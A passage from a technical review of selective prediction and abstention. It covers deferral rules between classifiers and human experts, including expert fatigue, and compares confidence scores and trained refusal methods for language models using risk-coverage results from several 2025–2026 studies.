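| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 25% | 71.4% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 25% | 39.7% | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 50% | 71.0% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | 25% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 34.5% |
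| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | 50% | 62.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |

The trained score was the best in every row, but it beat temperature scaling by at most 1.4 percentage points. Temperature scaling usually helped, though it slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet at the smaller budget.

The trained score also had an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.02 after temperature scaling. This isn't really a defect, because an image that the model would still get wrong if it continued should get a high stopping score. This is a reason to base the exit decision on a calibrated estimate of the gain from continuing, rather than on the calibrated probability that the current answer is correct.

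### People as recipients

Most of the experts in these experiments were simulated, which makes it easy to vary their accuracy but leaves out how people respond. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for staging liver fibrosis, or scarring, that divides cases between a model and radiologists. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early fibrosis, so a rule based on both their strengths can gain more than one based only on the model's confidence.

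The system in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0%. On the Obuchowski index, a version of AUROC for diseases with several ordered stages, it scored 0.92 on internal test data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets. These results are for the whole system, which also combined liver and spleen features and adapted to new data, so they don't isolate the benefit of the deferral rule.

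Dividing cases between a classifier and people can also change how well the people perform. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first examined which cases three methods defer to an expert: thresholding MSP, comparing the classifier's confidence with the expert's, and training the classifier and the deferral rule together. On chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training scans showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the scans with this condition when they deferred 10% of all scans. If the condition is equally rare in the test data, it would still make up only about 12% to 16% of the deferred scans, a more even mix than in the full set.

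Removing most of one class from the training data, but not from the test data, skewed the deferred set toward that class. On photographs of galaxies, that class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the confidence comparison.

Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. One group saw an even mix, and the others saw mostly one class or mostly the other. People who saw a highly uneven mix were less accurate on the class they saw most, whichever it was. This is surprising because research on airport screening and mammography suggests that people miss the rare class. They think that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after long runs of the same one, as students do in multiple-choice tests.

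That explanation comes from exploratory analyses, and classifying galaxies this way requires no expertise, so the effect on radiologists could be larger or smaller. But the experiment undermines the common assumption that an expert's accuracy on an input doesn't depend on which other inputs the system defers. An estimate of $\eta_2$ from a random sample of cases may therefore be wrong once the deferral rule is in use.

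With several experts, the system also has to choose among them. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does this without training a deferral model. It uses conformal prediction to produce a set of labels that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set has only one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it chooses an expert based on the labels in the set and how often each expert has confused one label with another.

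The method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses the experts' abilities to choose a recipient, but not to decide whether to defer. It could therefore defer an input that every available expert handles worse than the classifier. The 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it doesn't ensure that 90% of the accepted answers are right.

### Limited time and tired experts

If an expert tires, each deferred case makes them less accurate on later ones. Suppose every case lowers the expert's accuracy on each subsequent case by half a percentage point, and the expert will receive 20 more. Deferring one extra case now then means 0.10 fewer correct answers later, so it is worthwhile only if the gain on that case exceeds 0.10. With two cases left, a gain of more than 0.01 is enough. The cost $c$ in the deferral rule therefore changes during the day.

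Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that accounts for expert fatigue. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical workload. Their simulated experts improve during a short warm-up, then decline as they receive more deferred cases. One starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95%, drops to about 73% after handling half as many cases as the session contains, and continues to decline toward a minimum of 50%.

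The deferral policy bases each decision on the current input and the expert's workload so far. Zhang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer and penalties for deferring too many or too few cases. To answer about 40% of the inputs automatically, for example, they required it to defer between 55% and 65%. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same coverage, including with simulated experts whose fatigue patterns the policy had not encountered in training.

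The simulation is easier than a hospital in one respect: at any given workload, the expert is equally likely to be right on every input. If the inputs arrive in random order, the best policy is then to defer when the classifier's probability of being correct falls below a threshold that depends on the workload and the time left. The classifier's ranking is enough to decide which inputs to defer at each moment, so the advantage of Zhang and colleagues' approach should come from deciding when to rest the expert. A real radiologist's fatigue may affect difficult scans more than easy ones, and ranking by confidence would then no longer be a safe way to choose which scans to defer.

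A system can also try to learn during use how accurate its model is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this for a language model backed by congested experts, whose feedback arrives late and covers only some of the inputs. The paper measures learning by regret, which is how much worse the system performs than the best deferral policy, rather than by calibration error. In this and similar approaches, if experts see only the inputs on which the model has low confidence, the system can't learn how often the model's confident answers are wrong, so it has to send some of those to the experts as well.

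## Abstention in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To draw a risk-coverage curve for a model's free-text answers, an evaluator must decide what counts as one answer, who marks it right or wrong, and which number to use as its confidence score. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator only has to choose the confidence score, because the test already settles the other two.

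### One answer and one judge

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on factual questions with short answers. The models wrote out their reasoning and then put a final answer in a marked box, and only the boxed answer counted. They always chose the most probable next token, so every question had one fixed answer. The researchers excluded questions for which any of the compared methods gave a malformed output, because a missing answer has no confidence score. A deployed system would still have to handle those questions.

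A second language model, gpt-oss-20b, graded each boxed answer against a reference answer. On a sample of 300 outputs, its grades matched those of human markers 91% of the time. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it marked an answer wrong that the humans had accepted, so the measured error rates are probably several percentage points too high. The rate of these wrongly rejected answers was similar for the three kinds of model in the sample, at 8, 9 and 8 per hundred. Comparisons between models should therefore be more reliable than the error rates themselves, although grading errors could still account for a gap of one or two points.

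Longer replies are harder to score. If one of a reply's ten claims is false, the reply is an error under a rule that requires every claim to be true, but 90% correct under a rule that measures the fraction of true claims. The two rules give different risk-coverage curves for the same text.

### Scores for generated text

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For an answer with $L$ tokens, the summed log-likelihood is the logarithm of this product, and the average log-likelihood divides it by $L$:

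$$\ell_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \ln p(t_j \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}), \qquad \ell_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\ell_{\text{sum}}}{L}$$

The summed log-likelihood increases strictly with the answer's probability, so both rank questions in the same order. Ranking by the average log-likelihood per token, $\ell_{\text{avg}}$, gives the reverse of ranking by perplexity, $e^{-\ell_{\text{avg}}}$, so accepting the answers with the lowest perplexity is the same as accepting those with the highest average.

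The sum and the average of token log-probabilities can rank answers differently because answers differ in length. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.6 and another has four tokens with probability 0.8 each. The second answer has a total probability of 0.41, so the sum ranks it lower. But its average log-probability is −0.22, against −0.51 for the first, so the average ranks it higher.

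| Score | How the system computes it | Can it order questions differently from the answer's probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Reads the probability of the one token that gives the answer, such as "B" | No, if the answer is one token |
| Summed log-likelihood | Adds the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens | No |
| Average log-likelihood | Divides the sum by the number of tokens | Yes, if lengths differ |
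| Stated confidence | Prompts the model to write a number next to its answer | Yes |
| Self-verification | Shows the model its own answer and reads the probability of "True" | Yes |
| Agreement between samples | Generates several answers and counts those that match | Yes |
| Probe | Predicts correctness from the model's internal activations | Yes |

Changing the order in which inputs are ranked doesn't always improve it, and some of these scores produce many ties. A model that writes its confidence as a number tends to reuse a few round values, as GPT-5 did when it scored responses in Landesberg's study.

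Likelihood also has trouble with paraphrases. A model may split its probability between "Obama" and "Barack Obama" and so give each a modest likelihood without any doubt about the person. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra answers per question and put two in one group if each implied the other. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls in group $c$, the score is the negative of

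$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If seven of ten samples agree and the other three agree on a different answer, the semantic entropy $H$ is 0.61. If the other three all differ, $H$ is 0.94, so semantic entropy can separate two questions even when the most common answer is equally frequent in both.

Semantic entropy has two weaknesses as a confidence score. When ten sampled answers are grouped by meaning, only 42 combinations of group sizes are possible, so thousands of questions share at most 42 scores. The score also does not depend on the answer the system gives. If nine of the ten samples mean "Lyon" and the system's answer is "Paris", the entropy is low and the system answers "Paris" with high confidence. Counting the samples that match the system's own answer would reveal the mismatch.

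A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, like the correctness heads for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the last token of the response, using answers labeled right or wrong. The probe adds almost no computation, but it needs labeled answers, and a developer should refit it whenever the model changes.

### Three meanings of temperature

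Temperature can refer to three operations on a language model, and they affect abstention differently.

Rescaling a finished score, for example by dividing a probe's output by 2 before the final sigmoid, preserves the ranking of questions, so the system answers the same ones at matched coverage. Rescaling the log-odds of "True" against "False" also preserves the ranking. But if the system adds the probabilities of several spellings, such as "True" and "TRUE", dividing each token's logit by $T$ before adding can change the ranking.

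A developer may instead apply the temperature to the logits of the whole vocabulary and recompute the answer's likelihood. This is the many-class case from the section on temperature scaling. Suppose two one-token answers come from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. For the first, all the other tokens have logits 15 below the answer's. For the second, one other token is 2 below and the rest are 25 below. At $T = 1$ the answers have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.88. At $T = 1.5$ they have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.79, so their order reverses, because the other tokens in the first case now have a combined weight more than four times the answer's. In a longer answer, the temperature changes the probability of each token by a different amount.

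The sampling temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens. If the system's answer is itself a sample, changing this temperature changes the answers and their accuracy, so comparing two temperatures means comparing two predictors. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the answer stayed fixed and only the ten extra samples were random, so the sampling temperature affected only the score. At a temperature near zero, the samples would almost always agree, and nearly every question would get the same score.

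### Self-verification on two multiple-choice tests

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (May 2026), Phalod tested whether it is worth running a model a second time to check its own answer. The study covered five open-weight models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

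Phalod computed the likelihood of each listed option instead of having the models generate text. A softmax turned the options' log-likelihoods, averaged in one version and summed in the other, into probabilities. Phalod took the most probable option as the answer and its probability as the confidence. For self-verification, Phalod asked the model in a new prompt whether the answer chosen by average likelihood was correct, and measured the probability of "True" against "False". Average likelihood and self-verification therefore rank the same answers, while summed likelihood may choose different ones.

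The table gives the results for Qwen-7B.

| Test | Score | AUROC | AURC | ECE | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average likelihood | 0.555 | 0.364 | 0.166 | 0.369 | 0.362 |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 0.143 | 0.239 | 0.271 | 0.121 |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.235 | 0.148 |
| TruthfulQA | Average likelihood | 0.593 | 0.416 | 0.123 | 0.444 | 0.392 |
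| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 0.371 | 0.351 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 0.742 | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.375 | 0.257 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 0.369 to 0.271 without changing any answers. The ranking improved greatly, with normalized AURC falling from about 0.89, nearly that of a random order, to 0.17. Calibration got worse, as ECE increased.

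The first of those figures shows how weak the baseline was. Dividing by length may explain this. If all the options for a question have $L$ tokens, average likelihood equals summed likelihood at a temperature of $L$. Questions with longer options then get flatter probabilities and lower confidence, whether or not they are harder.

Summed likelihood had an even lower risk at 80% coverage, 0.235, and needed no second run. But better ranking can't explain the whole improvement. The answers chosen by average likelihood were right 60.2% of the time, so even the oracle ordering of them has a risk of 0.248 at 80% coverage. Summed likelihood beat that limit, so it must have chosen more correct answers. The same is true of Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B, the two other models that did well on ARC-Challenge. A fairer test of the scores would apply self-verification to the answers that summed likelihood chose.

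On TruthfulQA, self-verification helped Qwen-7B only a little, and summed likelihood was better on every measure of selective prediction. At a 10% error limit, coverage was 11.8% with summed likelihood and 0.3% with self-verification. Phalod suggests that self-verification may detect slips in reasoning but not fluent falsehoods, though he offers this as an interpretation because the two tests differ in many ways. It is plausible, since a misconception that produces a wrong answer could also lead the model to approve it.

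The wording of the prompt also affected the AUROC. For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, changing only the opening sentence of the verification prompt lowered it from 0.620 to 0.548. TinyLlama, the smallest model, had an AUROC of 0.363, so it tended to give "True" a higher probability for its wrong answers than for its right ones. Reversing that score would raise the AUROC to 0.637, higher than that of either likelihood score, but a developer would need labels to know that the score should be reversed.

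DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a model trained to reason at length, also did badly. It answered 27.8% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The experiment did not let it reason before choosing, so the result is little evidence of how well such a model can check its answers in normal use.

### Gemma 3 on easy and noisy questions

Rabanser and Papernot measured Gemma 3's confidence by the probability of the answer's first token. The models with 4 and 12 billion parameters both had a normalized AURC of about 0.35 on ARC-Challenge, far better than the 0.89 for average likelihood in Phalod's study. The two studies used different models and prompts (Gemma saw 25 worked examples first), but the contrast suggests that average likelihood was an easy baseline to beat.

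Rabanser and Papernot also split the general-knowledge test MMLU by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model had an E-AURC of 0.107 on the full test, 0.018 on the easiest quarter, and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute the increase to noise in the questions that no model could remove.

These figures support only part of that explanation. A random ranking has an E-AURC of at most 0.368, whatever the model's accuracy. The noisy quarter's 0.316 is at least 86% of the value for a random ranking, so the token probability ranked those answers poorly. Ambiguous questions would produce this result, but so would clear questions on which the model is confidently wrong. The easy quarter's 0.018 doesn't show whether the token probability ranked answers well, because a random ranking would give the same value if the model got about 98% of the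 questions right.

With the smaller model, temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the gap to the oracle unchanged, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. As with image classifiers, the ensemble may also have given better answers.

### Why a trained refusal gives a single point

Some developers train the model itself to write "I don't know". Such a model either answers or refuses, with no score to threshold, so its results on a test set are a single point on the risk-coverage plot. An operator can lower coverage by adding a confidence score and withholding low-scoring answers, but can't raise it, because the model has produced no answer to the questions it refused.

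Retraining with a different reward ought to move the point. TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for a refusal. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

This is Chow's rule with different costs. The model should answer when $p$ exceeds 25% if $r = -0.5$, and only when $p$ exceeds 75% if $r = 0.5$. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with these two rewards, its coverage on TriviaQA was 73.9% and 72.7%, respectively. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three question sets.

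In a separate sweep, a refusal reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, led to nearly full coverage. Raising the reward to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and raising it further had little effect. Reinforcement learning evidently did not teach these models the rule that would have earned the most reward.

### Trained abstention at matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, published in October 2026, compares trained refusal with thresholding. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, without giving the models access to documents. The training methods included TruthRL, R-Tuning (which fine-tunes a model to add whether it is sure of its answer) and UCPO (a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of refusals during training). They then set a threshold for each of the other systems so that it answered as many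 questions as the trained model.

One of these systems was the original model with a confidence score. Another used the paper's own two-stage method, Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS), which trains the model only to answer correctly and then thresholds a separate score. The table shows the average risk over the nine combinations of model and question set. Each row has its own coverages, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

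| Trained method | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, refusal reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Thresholding the original model was already better than R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL was better than thresholding the original model, and Zhang and colleagues asked where its advantage came from. If $r_0$ is the original model's error rate, the risk at coverage $c$ is exactly

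$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of refused questions that the original model got wrong. Thresholding doesn't change the answers, so it affects only $G_{\text{dis}}$.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, at 72.7% coverage, TruthRL had a risk of 16.2% and thresholding with semantic entropy had 22.1%. Better answers lowered TruthRL's relative risk by 6.1 points, while slightly worse refusals raised it by 0.2 points. Averaged over all nine cases, 84.3% of TruthRL's refusals fell on questions that the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for self-verification and 59.5% for the average log-likelihood of the answer. TruthRL therefore looks much better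 at choosing when to refuse than a weak score, but no better than a strong one. Feng and colleagues found much the same with image classifiers trained to abstain.

The accounting is exact, but it uses the original model's mistakes to evaluate TruthRL's refusals. Nobody knows whether the trained model would have made the same mistakes, because it did not answer those questions.

TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average over three refusal rewards. Almost all of this advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points, while TAPS was 0.3 points worse on the other two models. The 27 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same nine accuracy-trained models. The evidence better supports the claim that TAPS matches TruthRL while keeping coverage adjustable than the claim that it is more accurate.

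Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL's own answers on Qwen3-8B. At low coverage, this combination was competitive with TAPS, and sometimes better, on two of the three question sets. A developer who needs only a few reliable answers might therefore still benefit from training a model to refuse.

Training for accuracy lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the original model using the same score, by 3.6 points on average. But it sometimes damaged the ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions at 14.7% coverage, the risk with semantic entropy rose from 19.8% to 36.9%. This may be because training made all ten samples agree on many more questions, so that those questions tied for the top score and the system picked among them at random. With a probe fitted to the retrained model, the risk was 23.8%.

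### Training the confidence score itself

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's stated confidence as the selection score and trains the model to make that score more useful. Its method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), uses the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the training objective. The model writes an answer and a confidence. RLSR pools the answers from a batch of questions, sorts them from most to least confident, and gives the answer in position $t$ of $N$ a reward of $+w_t$ if it is right and $-w_t$ if it is wrong, where $w_t$ is $N$ times what an error in that position adds to AURC. In a batch of ten, the most confident answer gains or loses 2.93 and the least confident 0.10. Plain AURC would only penalise errors. Luo and colleagues added the reward for right answers because the model would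 otherwise learn nothing from them, and would not be pushed to state much higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

The total expected reward for a batch is highest when the answers are ranked by their probability of being right. However, each individual answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $w_t(2p-1)$ on average at position $t$, which is highest at the top of the list if $p$ is above one half and at the bottom if it is below. Training could therefore push stated confidence towards two extremes and create ties.

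Luo and colleagues contrast RLSR with an earlier method that rewards correctness and subtracts the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. This penalty is a Brier score, so it rewards a model both for calibration and for separating right answers from wrong ones. Luo and colleagues treat it as a reward for calibration alone, but they correctly argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction.

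They report that RLSR gives a substantially better risk-coverage trade-off than this method or a reward for correctness alone, both on tasks like those in training and on different ones. Because RLSR changes the answers as well as the confidences, a lower AURC by itself doesn't show how much of the gain came from ranking.

### Stopping in the middle of an answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes abstaining during generation to save that computation. A small network trained on the model's activations estimates, at every token, the probability that the final answer will be right. Generation stops as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold.

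The experiments tested Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench when the system answers only 10% of the problems. The two middle columns give results for the best method that makes the abstention decision before the model starts writing and the best that makes it at the 100th token.

| Model | No abstention | Before writing | At token 100 | At any token |
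|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

On GSM8K, both models answered 87% or 88% of the problems correctly, so abstention had less room to improve accuracy, which rose to 92% at 90% coverage. These comparisons are with methods that use less of the response. A probe on the finished response would use more of it but would save no computation.

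A system that can stop at any token completes an answer only if its estimate never falls below the threshold. This is equivalent to thresholding a single confidence score, the lowest estimate over the whole response. Applying a strictly increasing map at every token doesn't change which estimate is lowest, so the responses keep the same order. This explains why Davidov and colleagues found that such maps leave accuracy at a given abstention rate exactly unchanged. Calibration matters if the operator sets the threshold directly, as the value of handing the problem to someone else.

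With exact probabilities, the stopping rule never does worse on average than always finishing, but it can stop too early. Suppose a fallback is worth 0.4 and the current chance of success is 0.35. If the next step is equally likely to raise that chance to 0.7 or lower it to zero, waiting is worth 0.55, more than the 0.4 from stopping now, because the system can still take the fallback if the chance falls to zero. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can be valuable when they compare their rule with fixed stopping points. Their proof that the rule is optimal assumes that the underlying model already writes the best possible answers.

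Deciding later whether to abstain also uses more tokens. When the system abstained on 10% of problems, deciding later saved 63% to 86% as much computation as abstaining before the first token. At 90% abstention, it saved 92% to 95% as much.

### Other tasks and frontier models

None of these experiments tested abstention in a current frontier model. The models that answered or refused had between 1.1 and 12 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 only to check the marking. The results about order follow from arithmetic, so they hold for a model of any size. Which score ranks answers best has to be found by experiment, and it already varied among the small models. Self-verification improved from Qwen-1.5B to Qwen-7B on both of Phalod's tests, but two models are too few to support extrapolating to far larger models trained differently.

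The network that Davidov and colleagues trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there, and the reverse transfer was only slightly worse. But both sets contain mathematics problems with checkable answers, and self-verification transferred much less well from science questions to questions about misconceptions. The old threshold may also be wrong for a new task even if the ranking is good, and setting separate thresholds for groups of questions doesn't rule this out.

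Answer likelihood may be a poor guide to correctness for models that reason before they answer. Once a model has reached a result in its reasoning, the final tokens mostly repeat it, and their probability can be close to 1 whether or not the result is right. This would explain why likelihood did so badly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where every model reasoned first. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, 43.8% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with about 40% if it had withheld answers at random.

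The choice of score also depends on access to the model. A probe needs the model's activations, which companies using a hosted model usually can't see, and some providers don't reveal token probabilities either. These companies can still ask the model to state its confidence or compare several sampled answers, but both methods produce more ties, and sampling takes several times the computation.

Zhang and colleagues suggest next testing larger models, question answering with retrieved documents, and tasks in which a model uses tools. When a model uses tools, an error may do damage before there is a final answer to withhold. The system would therefore need a score for each action and a rule for deciding which actions are wrong.
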